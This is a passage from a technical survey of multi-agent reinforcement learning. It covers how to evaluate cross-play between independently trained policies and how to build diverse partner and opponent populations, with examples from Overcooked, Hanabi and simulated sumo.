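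Gessler and colleagues use state augmentation to test whether the mismatch in a full-sized game comes mainly from unfamiliar states or from incompatible conventions. They divide training into ten rounds. At the start of each round, all the policies play with one another, and every tenth state from those games goes into a shared pool. Each policy then trains only with its own partner, as in ordinary self-play, but its episodes begin from states drawn at random from the pool. It therefore practises in situations that other policies create without training alongside them. The total amount of training stays the same. If cross-play scores then rise close to self-play scores, unfamiliar states were the main problem, and if the gap remains, the conventions are incompatible.

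| Layout | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play, augmented states | Cross-play, augmented states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination (original Overcooked) | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring (original) | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit (original) | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Demo Cook Simple (Overcooked V2) | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring (V2) | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
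| Test-Time Simple (V2) | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can cope with unfamiliar states and is a poor benchmark for coordination. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where augmentation closed almost the whole gap. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it more than doubled the cross-play scores but left gaps of 71 and 44 points. Some of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring could be a real clash between strategies, since Gessler and colleagues think the layout has two equally good ones. The method also makes the runs slightly less independent, because all ten draw on the same pool.

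In Overcooked V2, augmentation made little difference on the Grounded Coordination Ring and Test-Time Simple layouts, as expected when cooks must agree on what a signal means. But it closed more than half the gap on Demo Cook Simple, so even a benchmark built to test conventions partly measures familiarity.

Varying the task can also broaden an agent's experience. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained agents with a single partner across many environments, and the agents learned cooperative skills that carried over to new partners.

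### Statistical traps

Five runs give twenty off-diagonal cells, but these are not independent measurements, because each run appears in eight of them. Treating the doorway cells as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 for the cross-play average of 4.6. Chance differences in how the runs divide between the two conventions add more uncertainty than that. If each run is equally likely to adopt either convention, these differences alone give the average a standard deviation of 1.1. The five runs could also have split four to one, for an average of about 6.0, or all agreed, for about 8.75.

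Forkel and colleagues describe a correct estimate that uses each run in only one cross-play pairing, so eight runs give only four independent numbers. Wolski and colleagues adopt this method. Forkel and colleagues used the ordinary method for their main Hanabi table, partly to match earlier work and partly because a single two-player run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor.

Scores tend to fall into clusters, as they do in the doorway matrix, and a small sample can miss a cluster. With two equally likely conventions, the chance that all S runs adopt the same one is 1 in 2^(S−1), which is 25% for three runs, 6% for five and under 1% for eight. Three seeds are therefore weak evidence that a method has no gap. For this reason, Wolski and colleagues trained eight runs of each version of their program, each taking up to nine hours.

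Weak runs distort the cross-play average more than the self-play average, because each run accounts for one of the S diagonal cells but two out of every S off-diagonal cells. If a sixth doorway run scored 1 with every run, itself included, the self-play average would fall from 9.6 to 8.2, about 15%, and the cross-play average from 4.6 to 3.4, about 26%. In one version of the program that Wolski and colleagues tested, three of the eight seeds were much weaker than the others, and those three would take part in 36 of the 56 off-diagonal pairings. Using each run only once makes the error bars valid but doesn't remove the distortion, because randomly chosen pairs include a weak run just as often on average. The remedy is to report the self-play scores, the cut-off used to exclude weak runs and the number of runs it removed.

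Choosing the best run after testing inflates a method's score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues report 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 in cross-play for a published Hanabi agent, but they had picked that agent from several for its cross-play score. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten agents with SAD, a self-play method from the same 2019 work as the published agent, and these averaged 14.12 in cross-play. The two training set-ups may differ in other ways, but selection alone would make the published agent's cross-play score higher than the average.

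### Partners from a different program

The runs in an ordinary cross-play matrix all come from the same code. Another team's implementation of the same published method could differ in details that papers often leave out, and these details can affect training. Wolski and colleagues tested how much this matters in the game Yokai by writing 22 versions of a method called Other-Play and training eight seeds of each, 176 policies in all. The versions differed in network type, entropy bonus, learning-rate schedule, initial weights and similar details. Other-Play randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game, such as colours, during training so that agents gain nothing from an arbitrary choice between them.

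The researchers discarded the eleven versions whose average self-play score was below 5. Among the rest, policies from the same version but different seeds averaged 4.89 when paired (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and policies from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). For this method and this game, changing the seed tested compatibility about as severely as changing the code. The result may not carry over to plain self-play, because Other-Play is designed to keep agents from forming arbitrary conventions. In the Hanabi experiments of Forkel and colleagues, policies trained with different entropy bonuses were compatible only when the bonuses were large and close to each other.

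Partners trained by a different method are further away still. Yu and colleagues trained ten Hanabi agents with each of three self-play methods and tried all 900 pairings. For each one they let the agent play with its new partner and counted how often the agent's training partner would have made the same choice as the new one:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau_t) = \pi_{\text{train}}(\tau_t)\right]$$

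Here τ_t is what the partner has observed and done up to its decision t, and the bracket equals 1 when the two choices match. Scores rose almost linearly with this share, with correlations between 0.874 and 0.905 for the three methods. The agents' own training method mattered less than one might expect, as those trained with the VDN method averaged 7.70 with each other and 9.97 with agents from the other two methods.

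Chirra and colleagues therefore treat good cross-play between seeds as necessary but not sufficient for working with unfamiliar partners. In the simplest Overcooked kitchen, Gessler and colleagues found a gap of only 2 points between seeds. But when they played in that kitchen with agents from an earlier public demonstration, the agents got stuck if the person did something harmless, such as leaving plates on several counters. Similarly, the driving policies agreed with each other in cross-play but reached their goals less often when the other cars replayed recorded human journeys. Recorded cars don't react to the policy, so some of that drop would probably have happened even if the policy had understood human drivers well.

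## Building a set of policies from independent training runs

When cross-play shows that separate training runs have formed different conventions, those runs can supply the set of policies. The simplest method is to run the same training program N times with different seeds, save copies of each policy along the way, discard the useless ones, and freeze the rest so that they stop learning. The runs don't interact, so they can run in parallel on separate machines. The practitioner has to decide how many runs to make, what to change besides the seed, and which copies to keep.

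### The partner set of Fictitious Co-Play

The first stage of Fictitious Co-Play follows this method closely. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 policies by self-play in a version of Overcooked, changing only the random seed between runs. Each run lasted a billion steps, with a checkpoint saved every ten million, or 100 per run. They kept three checkpoints from each run: the first, an untrained network that acts more or less at random; the last; and the one that scored closest to half the final reward. They then trained a single agent with these 96 frozen policies as partners.

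They chose the middle checkpoint by score rather than by training time. Scores often rise steeply and then level off, so a policy halfway through training may already play nearly as well as the finished one.

Each run took at least three days on one graphics processor, so the 32 runs took at least 96 processor-days. The checkpoints required no extra training, since every run passes through the weaker stages anyway.

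### Skill levels mattered more than architectures or extra seeds

Strouse and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to measure its contribution. They trained agents with four versions of the partner set. Two versions varied the partners' architecture. Some networks had memory and some did not, and their layers were either 16 or 256 units wide. Each combination of memory and width had eight runs, so the total stayed at 32.

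Each agent then cooked with partners it had not trained with. These were a policy trained to imitate recorded human games, 60 self-play policies from new seeds, and a group of untrained networks. Scores are average deliveries per game across five kitchens and five seeds of each agent.

| Test partner | All three checkpoints | Final policies only | All checkpoints, varied architectures | Final policies only, varied architectures |
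|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play policies | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier checkpoints, the score with the human-like partner fell by more than half. Varying the architectures recovered some of the loss, but it did not improve the score when the checkpoints were included. Adding more seeds did not replace the checkpoints. In a separate test, agents trained with four runs and their checkpoints made 8.4 deliveries with the human-like partner, compared with 4.7 for agents trained with the final policies of 32 runs.

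The likely reason is that finished policies are all competent. They may take different routes or use different pots, but each reliably does its share, so an agent that trains only with them can learn its own half of the job and wait for its partner to do the rest. An untrained partner wanders about or stands in the way, and in most of the kitchens the agent can still score by making whole soups alone. With a half-trained partner, the agent has to notice which jobs aren't getting done. Small networks without memory probably become weaker partners, which would explain why they helped only when the set had no other weak partners.

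The test with the 60 self-play policies favours the full method, because a third of them were untrained and another third half-trained, like the training partners. The human-like partner is the fairer test. Even so, experiments by Gessler and colleagues showed that the original Overcooked mostly tests whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar states. Weak partners create many such states.

Checkpoints should help less when the difficulty is matching a partner's convention, because a half-trained policy is usually already learning the same convention as the finished one. Teiletche and colleagues made a similar comparison with four seeds in each of four games, using scripted test partners, and checkpoints did not clearly help in any game. In one game, two agents score 2 points if they meet at the same one of four landmarks. Agents trained with finished partners averaged 1.01, and agents trained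 with early, middle and final checkpoints averaged 0.93. In a large Overcooked kitchen the averages were 63 and 41, but both varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

### When untrained partners are useless

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, split the controls of a simulated moon lander between two players, with one on the main engine and the other on the side thrusters. An untrained partner on the thrusters kept crashing the craft whatever the other player did, so a learner paired with it got no useful signal. The researchers therefore saved a partner from each of 15 training runs at 33%, 66% and 100% of peak performance, which gave them 45 partners.

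They also had to change how the partners trained. When both players started from scratch, the craft crashed every time. When both started from a policy that could already fly, their scores barely rose, so there were no intermediate skill levels to save. They therefore trained each thruster policy from scratch alongside a frozen, competent policy controlling the main engine.

### What else to change between runs

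Learning settings, especially the entropy bonus, can matter more than architecture. A large bonus can make separate runs compatible, which is useful if one of them will be the final product but counterproductive when building a varied set. In the pet game of Forkel and colleagues, for example, a large enough bonus led separately trained pairs to the same reliable option, so five such runs would produce five copies of one policy.

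The effect also shows up in larger games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) compared five self-play runs at a bonus weight of 0.01 with five at 0.05, and the runs with the larger bonus often learned the same strategy.

Changing many settings at once wastes training runs, because some combinations train poorly. Wolski and colleagues had to discard half the versions of Other-Play they trained, and all the ones they kept used networks with memory. Changing the code made the policies differ no more than changing the seed did, so it would have added little to a partner set.

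Simmons and colleagues varied the partners' physical limits. Each partner took 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it saw, 60 to 80 to press a key, and 120 to 150 to recover before the next input, with its values drawn at random from these ranges, which were measured in people. Each also had its own threshold for noticing small changes in speed and tilt. In preliminary tests these partners played more like people than unconstrained policies did, and agents trained with 45 of them matched the strongest of three rival methods. The planned study with 100 human participants had not yet taken place.

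### How many runs to find a rare solution

If one run finds the wanted solution with probability p, solving the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, for N gives the number of runs needed to find it at least once with probability C:

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 95% chance and a small p, this is roughly 3/p. Raising the target to 99% takes about half as many runs again.

In the stag hunt, the upper bound on p that Tang and colleagues proved is 26.5% when a lone stag hunter loses 5 points and 1.95% when the loss is 100. A 95% chance of reaching the stag therefore takes at least 10 runs with the smaller loss and 153 with the larger. The last column uses the lower chances calculated earlier for exact gradients.

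| Loss for a lone stag hunter | Minimum runs, from the bound | Runs with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10 | 72 |
| −20 | 33 | 724 |
| −50 | 78 | 4,049 |
| −100 | 153 | 15,583 |

A practitioner who can recognise a good score can stop at the first successful run. If each run succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p runs on average, or about 4 when p is 26.5% and about 51 when p is 1.95%.

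Outside toy games, nobody knows in advance the probability p that a run finds a given solution, and a few failed runs give little information about it. If p is 26%, ten runs will all miss the solution about 5% of the time. Thirty failures in a row would be reasonable evidence that p is below 10%.

### How many runs for a set of partners

Building a set of training partners takes more runs than a search that needs only one success, because the set should cover all the conventions an agent is likely to meet. In the landmark game, Teiletche and colleagues trained four seeds in each of five experiments, which covered an average of only 2.8 of the four landmarks. In one experiment the seeds covered all four, and in another every seed chose the western landmark.

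Chance alone accounts for this result, which Teiletche and colleagues describe as a collapse to a few conventions. If each run picked one of the four landmarks at random with equal odds, four runs would cover 2.7 landmarks on average, and a 95% chance of covering all four would take 16 runs. With 24 equally likely solutions, as in the four-agent game of Fu and colleagues, seeing every one would take about 91 runs on average. Uneven odds would raise the number of runs needed.

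Measured scores level off sooner than this arithmetic might suggest. Agents that Strouse and colleagues trained with 4 runs made 8.4 deliveries with the human-like partner. The figure was 9.1 with 8 runs, 10.2 with 16, 10.6 with 32, 10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128. Going from 32 to 128 runs quadrupled the computing but added 0.2 deliveries, less than the variation between seeds. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games could need an unrealistically large set of policies.

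The benefit of larger populations also depends on the game. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found that they helped in Overcooked and Capture the Flag but made no difference in two other games.

The number of different behaviours in the set matters, and copies don't add to it. Teiletche and colleagues showed this with partners that a language model had written as program code. They always trained with eight partners but varied the number of distinct ones from one to eight, using duplicates for the rest. With one or two distinct partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one of the four test partners. With three or more, the worst score rose sharply, and the average score improved little beyond four.

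### Removing weak and duplicate policies

When building a set of partners, the cut-off for removing weak policies depends on whether an able player can still score with the weakest partner. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) started with 50 checkpoints for each layout, dropped those with an average return of 20 or less, and drew 20 partners at random from the rest. A filter like this removes failed runs, but in the kitchens used by Strouse and colleagues it would also have removed the untrained partners that their method included on purpose. It is safer to filter the runs by final score first and then decide which early checkpoints to keep.

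The cross-play matrix shows which policies are duplicates. Two policies that score as well together as each does with its own partner effectively follow the same convention. In the doorway example, runs 1 to 3 formed one such group and runs 4 and 5 another. Tang and colleagues note that an adaptive agent's training set needs only one policy from each equilibrium. Duplicates do little harm except to skew the agent's practice. An agent that draws partners evenly from all five doorway runs meets the first convention 60% of the time.

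*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) offers a more principled test, which chooses partners by how an agent should respond to them. A response counts only if it is the best one to some possible partner, and the set needs only one partner for each such response. In the corridor, a walker who always keeps right and one who keeps right 70% of the time call for the same response, so the second is redundant. An untrained cook calls for a different response from a skilled one, since the agent has to do all the work itself, so by this test the untrained cook belongs in the set. The full test is intractable because it would mean checking each response against infinitely many partners, so the method approximates it with a fixed number of policies.

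### Several policies from one run

Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues (2021), in *SEERL*, get several policies for the price of one run by changing the learning rate, which sets how large a step each update takes. The rate starts high, falls almost to zero, then jumps back up, and the cycle repeats M times in a run of T steps:

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)+1\right)$$

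Here α₀ is the highest learning rate and t is the current step. With a million steps and five cycles, the rate falls to near zero every 200,000 steps, and the program then saves a snapshot of the policy. The jump back to a high rate is meant to push the policy out of its local optimum so that it settles somewhere else. The program then uses data already collected in training to choose snapshots that make few errors and differ from the others.

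Between three and seven cycles worked well. With more, each cycle was too short for the policy to settle. Choosing each action by a vote among five snapshots gave an average of 821 points in the video game Breakout, compared with 682 for ordinary training with the same algorithm.

Saphal and colleagues tested only single-agent tasks, and their method may transfer poorly to games with conventions. Their snapshots differed from one another much less than independently trained policies did. They consider this an advantage for voting, but it is a drawback in a set of partners. A larger gradient step is also unlikely to change a convention. Once both walkers in the corridor keep right, the gradient favors keeping right, so a larger step only reinforces that convention.

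### Many policies in one network

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ScaPT, a method in which all the partners share most of one network. The shared part processes what the player has seen, including its memory of earlier turns, and each partner has its own small two-layer network that turns the result into an action. Adding a partner therefore requires only one more small network. Training a population of these partners for two-player Hanabi took about 15 hours on two graphics processors.

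The main saving is in memory. Hui and colleagues trained agents for five-player Hanabi with at most 128 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory. Within those limits, two earlier methods, TrajeDi and MEP, could fit only one partner because they keep a separate store of past experience for each, while ScaPT could fit eight. Paired with agents from ordinary self-play methods, ScaPT's best agents averaged 11.4 out of 25, compared with 6.7 for MEP and 4.2 for TrajeDi.

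Partners that share a network become alike unless something prevents it. ScaPT therefore adds a training term that lowers a partner's estimate of an action's value when another partner has chosen that action. When Hui and colleagues removed the term, the partners soon made the same choice in almost every situation. Training scores stayed high, but the agent did worse with unfamiliar partners. Raising the term's weight to ten times its usual value did not make the partners more varied, and they played worse.

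More partners did not always help. In the five-player game, ScaPT's score with self-play agents rose from 6.2 with two partners to 11.4 with five, stayed there with eight and fell to 9.1 with fifteen. TrajeDi and MEP also did worse with fifteen partners than with eight when Hui and colleagues ran them inside the same shared network, so ScaPT's diversity term can't be the only cause of the drop. Every model trained for the same number of rounds, so each of the fifteen partners may have had too little practice.

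### When seeds alone fail

Training with more seeds finds the missing solutions when all of them are equally easy to reach, as with the four landmarks, because each run is as likely to end at one as at another. When training finds one solution far more easily than the rest, extra seeds mostly produce copies of it.

Teiletche and colleagues found that, across 20 self-play policies in a large Overcooked kitchen, fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of the cooking steps they counted, while scooping soup made up 3% and serving it almost none. An agent trained with such partners never has to handle onions, because its partner always does. Agents trained on sets of these policies scored zero when paired with a scripted cook that only fetched dishes and served, and adding early checkpoints to the sets made no difference. But the policies hardly ever served soup, so they had not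 learned the whole task, and longer training might have made them more varied as well as more skilled.

How much independent runs differ also depends on the kitchen's layout. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, self-play seeds tended to converge on one strategy in two simple kitchens. Two more complicated kitchens allowed several strategies, and cross-play scores there were very low.

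A small cross-play test can therefore show whether more seeds are worth training. If five competent runs score as well when paired with each other as they do in self-play, a sixth will probably learn the same strategy, and getting new strategies will require changing the training.

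## Choosing which partners each policy trains with

Policies trained in independent runs never play together, so they keep their different conventions but don't learn to play with each other. The alternative is to train several policies with each other in one run. The practitioner then has to choose which policies train together, and this choice affects the whole set because a training partner usually learns from the games too.

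### Why a pool on a shared reward becomes alike

The simplest scheme, population play, trains all the policies at once and pairs them at random for each game. Suppose five walkers in the corridor start out keeping right with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If each trained with a copy of itself, the first three would learn to keep right and the other two to keep left, so the set would contain both conventions.

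If each walker instead meets the other four equally often, its slope is still 2q − 1, but q is now the average of the other four. The walker at 0.3 faces an average of 0.625, so its slope is 0.25. The slopes for the walkers at 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. No walker's gradient points left, and the two left-leaning walkers shift toward the right fastest.

The same happens in a pool of any size. With n walkers, the slopes of walkers i and j differ by

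$$(2q_i - 1) - (2q_j - 1) = -\frac{2}{n-1}\,(p_i - p_j)$$

where qᵢ is the average of everyone except walker i. The minus sign means that the gap between any two walkers shrinks. The average of the whole pool, m, has a slope of 2m − 1 and so moves away from one half. The pool ends up on whichever side its average leaned towards at the start. Every pair inside it then passes smoothly, but all five walkers still collide with a left-keeper from outside.

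Strouse and colleagues give this as the reason population play does little better than self-play when the reward is shared. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) report results that fit this explanation in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution*. They trained pools of five in four Overcooked kitchens and tested them with a partner that imitates recorded human games. Population play averaged 45 points across the kitchens, and plain self-play averaged 40.

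Pools can also collapse in competitive games. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a pairing scheme as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first learns from their games. When every agent trains against every other, they all have the same objective. In rock-paper-scissors with a continuous range of moves, such populations tended to move from strategy to strategy together. When the arrows formed a ring, so that each agent trained only to beat the next one, the agents specialised and together covered more of the strategies.

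The choice of opponent matters more in some games than in others. Garnelo and colleagues prove that if a single number captures each player's strength, a small improvement against one opponent is an improvement against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, training against rock makes a policy play paper more often and therefore do worse against scissors, so what it learns from a mixture of opponents can cancel out.

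In the much larger game StarCraft II, the ring did badly. Garnelo and colleagues trained populations of four agents and tested them against simpler agents that each followed a fixed strategy. When everyone trained against everyone, the population's best agent won 47% of its games, compared with 30% for the ring and 44% for agents that trained only against past versions of themselves (self-play). The everyone-against-everyone population also built 89% of the available unit types, compared with 53% for the self-play population. So a pool that trains together does not always collapse, at least when the game is competitive and has room for many strategies.

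### Sub-policy ensembles

Lowe and colleagues developed their version of the pool for MADDPG, the training method their paper introduces. In MADDPG, each agent has a policy and a critic, a second network that estimates the agent's return. The critic takes the observations and actions of all agents as input, but only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

In the ensemble version, agent i has K separate sub-policies instead of one policy. At the start of each episode, the program picks one of the K at random for each agent, and that sub-policy plays the whole episode. The purpose is to stop an agent from fitting itself to one opponent's habits, since the opponent's behaviour now changes from episode to episode. Agent i maximises the ensemble objective

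$$J_e(\mu_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[R_i \mid \mu_i^{(k)}\right]$$

Here μᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the agent's k-th sub-policy, and the term after the sum is the expected value of the agent's return Rᵢ in episodes where it uses that sub-policy. Each of the K sub-policies is equally likely to be drawn, so the objective is the average of their expected returns.

MADDPG learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which it draws random samples. Because different sub-policies act in different episodes, each one has its own buffer, Dᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. The gradient for the weights of sub-policy k is

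$$\nabla_{\theta_i^{(k)}} J_e(\mu_i) = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},a\sim D_i^{(k)}}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i^{(k)}}\mu_i^{(k)}(a_i \mid o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q^{\mu_i}(\mathbf{x},a_1,\dots,a_N)\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i^{(k)}(o_i)}\right]$$

The first factor in the brackets measures how the action changes with the weights. The second, which comes from the critic Q, measures how the return would change if agent i acted slightly differently. Their product gives the direction in which to move the weights. oᵢ is agent i's own observation, and **x** is the information about all agents that the critic receives.

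The factor 1/K appears because sub-policy k plays only one episode in K, so a change in its weights affects only that share of the average return. The factor has almost no effect on training, because Lowe and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each gradient by its recent size and so cancels a constant factor. The main drawback is that each sub-policy gets only 1/K of the training experience.

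To speed up convergence, "Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments" also requires all the cooperating agents to use the same policies in any given episode, and likewise all the adversaries. With four teammates and K = 2, this reduces the possible line-ups from 16 to two, so each sub-policy has fewer combinations of teammates to learn to work with.

The rule also limits what the ensemble can do. Each line-up can settle on its own convention because its members never team up with those of the other, so the sub-policies train against varied opponents but not with varied teammates. Without the rule, they would have to work in every combination, and the corridor example suggests that they would drift towards a single convention.

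The experiments compared ensembles with single policies on both sides of three competitive games. In keep-away, an adversary that doesn't know which landmark is the goal tries to occupy the goal that the other agent wants to reach. In physical deception, two cooperating agents try to hide the goal from an adversary. In predator–prey, the adversary is a fast prey that four slower agents chase. The table gives the adversary's results over 1,000 trials.

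| Game and measure | Single-policy adversary, single-policy agents | Ensemble adversary, single-policy agents | Single-policy adversary, ensemble agents | Ensemble adversary, ensemble agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away: frames at the goal (adversary wants more) | 7.94 | 8.35 | 7.74 | 8.11 |
| Physical deception: frames at the goal (adversary wants more) | 4.25 | 5.55 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Predator–prey: times caught (adversary wants fewer) | 0.201 | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.17 |

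Against single-policy agents, an ensemble helped the adversary in all three games. The adversary held the goal 5% longer in keep-away and 31% longer in physical deception, and the prey, which is the adversary in the third game, was caught 38% less often. Ensembles helped the agents less, cutting a single-policy adversary's time at the goal by 3% or 4% and catching the prey 5% more often.

Lowe and colleagues give no measure of spread for these figures. A thousand trials measure one set of trained policies fairly well, but they don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated, so the 5% gain in keep-away could easily be luck. The paper is also inconsistent about which games were used. The text lists keep-away and cooperative navigation, with K = 3, and predator–prey, with K = 2. The results table has physical deception instead of cooperative navigation, which has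 no adversary, so the value of K for physical deception is uncertain.

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) points out that the ensemble objective measures only average performance against opponents drawn with equal probability. A policy that loses badly to one opponent in three can still have a good average. An alternative is to train each agent as if all the others were acting against it, which protects it in the worst case.

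The other weakness is that nothing keeps the sub-policies different. Shen and How (2019), in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games*, warn that some can become near copies, which add computation but no variety. The added computation is considerable because every sub-policy has to train against the ensembles of all the other agents. Enlarging an ensemble may make it more robust but slows training, and there is no principled way to choose its size without a measure of robustness.

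### Pools of sumo wrestlers

Bansal and colleagues tested a pool of policies in simulated sumo, where each wrestler tries to knock the other over or push it out of the ring. They found that policies trained for very long overfitted to their opponent and did worse against opponents from other seeds. To counter this, they trained three policies at once and drew each policy's opponent for each game at random from the current and older versions of all three, including the policy itself.

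For comparison, Bansal and colleagues ran self-play three times with a single policy. From the pool of three and from the three separate runs, they took the policy with the highest average training reward over the last 500 iterations, then had the two play 800 games against each other. The policy from the pool won significantly more often with humanoid bodies, but the two were about equal with four-legged "ants". Bansal and colleagues suspect, but did not measure, that ants behave much the same in every run, so that a pool of ants offers little variety.

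Picking the winners by training reward adds some noise. A self-play policy's reward depends on its own opponents, so a policy that beats weak opponents can have a higher reward than one that struggles against strong ones. The policies picked for the single-policy side and for the pool may therefore not have been the best available.

### Fixed, random, best and worst partners

Xue and colleagues compared pairing schemes in cooperative games using MAZE, their method for tasks in which the two players have different abilities, such as a kitchen where only one cook can reach the onions. MAZE keeps a population of five agents and another of five partners. In each generation, every agent gets a partner, and the pair trains together for five rounds of updates. The program then chooses the partners for the next generation. Both players learn, and each policy gets a bonus for acting differently from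 the rest of its own population.

Researchers compared four ways of assigning partners. An agent could keep the same partner throughout, get a random one in each generation, get the one it currently scored best with, or get the one it currently scored worst with. They tested the results in four kitchens with four kinds of partner, for 16 tests in all, and ranked the schemes from 1 (best) to 4 in each. The table shows the average rank, along with the scores with the partner that imitates people.

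| Kitchen | Same partner | Best match | Worst match | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, with unequal skills | 69.5 | 105.0 | 98.7 | 118.6 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 43.5 | 127.0 | 123.3 | 112.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, second version | 60.4 | 107.6 | 103.4 | 111.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.0 |
| Average rank over all 16 tests | 3.31 | 2.75 | 2.38 | 1.56 |

An agent that always trains with the same partner learns a convention that works only with that partner, and in three of the four kitchens it scored far below agents trained under the other three schemes. In those kitchens, the other three schemes mostly scored within 20 points of each other, with standard deviations of 9 to 24 over five seeds. This is strong evidence for changing partners but weak evidence for choosing them at random rather than by score. Random pairing also takes the least computation,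 because it needs no test games between all the agents and partners beforehand.

Both ways of pairing by score have a plausible drawback. An agent paired with its best match can keep practising what it can already do, while an agent paired with its worst match practises what it finds hardest but may earn too little reward to learn from. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained language models to compete on mathematics problems, and its results are consistent with this, though the differences are small. After two rounds of training, models paired with the opponent furthest from them in strength scored 0.861, those paired with the closest scored 0.875, and a model trained alone scored 0.857.

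Whether a diversity bonus helps also depends on changing partners. Xue and colleagues started with a bare version of MAZE that used fixed pairs, then added its parts one at a time. Adding only the bonus did not improve the average rank (3.94 versus 3.88, where lower is better), since each agent still met just one partner. Random pairing alone improved the rank to 3.31, and adding both improved it to 2.50. The partners were also learning, and random pairing without the bonus probably made them more alike, as it did the walkers.

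The games an agent learns from also matter. In Hanabi, Hui and colleagues compared six ways of training one main agent alongside a pool of partners that were still learning. Training worked worst when the main agent played only with the partners, and best when it also played with a copy of itself. Having the partners play with their own copies as well did not help further.

### Partners from earlier in training

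Checkpoints can serve as opponents as well as partners. In competitive games they mainly prevent forgetting. A policy that always faces the newest opponent can lose the ability to beat earlier ones, a well-known self-play problem described in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A stored opponent also stays fixed while the learner adapts to it. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the mixture of opponents changes only when a new version enters the pool, so the learner faces a series of fixed mixtures rather than a constantly changing opponent. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which trains a card-playing agent, keeps the same opponent for 64 games in a row.

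How far back in training to draw opponents from depends on the game. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo wrestlers against opponents drawn evenly from different stretches of the training history, then had the resulting policies wrestle each other.

| Opponents during training | Humanoid: average win rate | Ant: average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent 20% of versions | 40% | 36% |
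| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

The win rates don't average 50% because many bouts are draws. Training against the newest version was the worst choice for both bodies. The ant did best when it trained against versions from the whole history, and the humanoid did best with versions from the more recent half. Bansal and colleagues think the earliest humanoids were useless opponents because they couldn't stand up and lost within a few steps, whereas even an untrained ant is hard to push out of a small ring.

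Training against old versions of a policy can also be less effective than training against the current one when training is short. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained policies for Big 2, a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Each training run took less than a day on a laptop. Each policy then played against three copies of a rule-based player called Smart, so an equally good player would win 25% of the time. A policy trained against its current self won 43.5% of 1,000 games, and one trained against its earlier versions won 40.6%. This gap could be due to chance, and each method had only one training run. But training against the current version also gave better results against two weaker opponents, and in all three tests with a second learning algorithm. Patwa expects that old versions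 might help in longer training.

In the same experiment, training against a single fixed opponent worked poorly. A policy that trained only against Smart won 37.8% of its games against Smart, less than either of the policies that had never played it. Patwa's explanation is that a player with fixed rules keeps leading the game into the same kinds of situation, so the learner sees too few others.

Recent projects mix current and older opponents. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, the learner plays 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against stored versions, favouring those that still beat it. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, the learner first trained mostly against recent opponents. Progress levelled off after about three million steps, perhaps because the policy had adapted to one narrow style, and training then continued against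 a wider range of past opponents.

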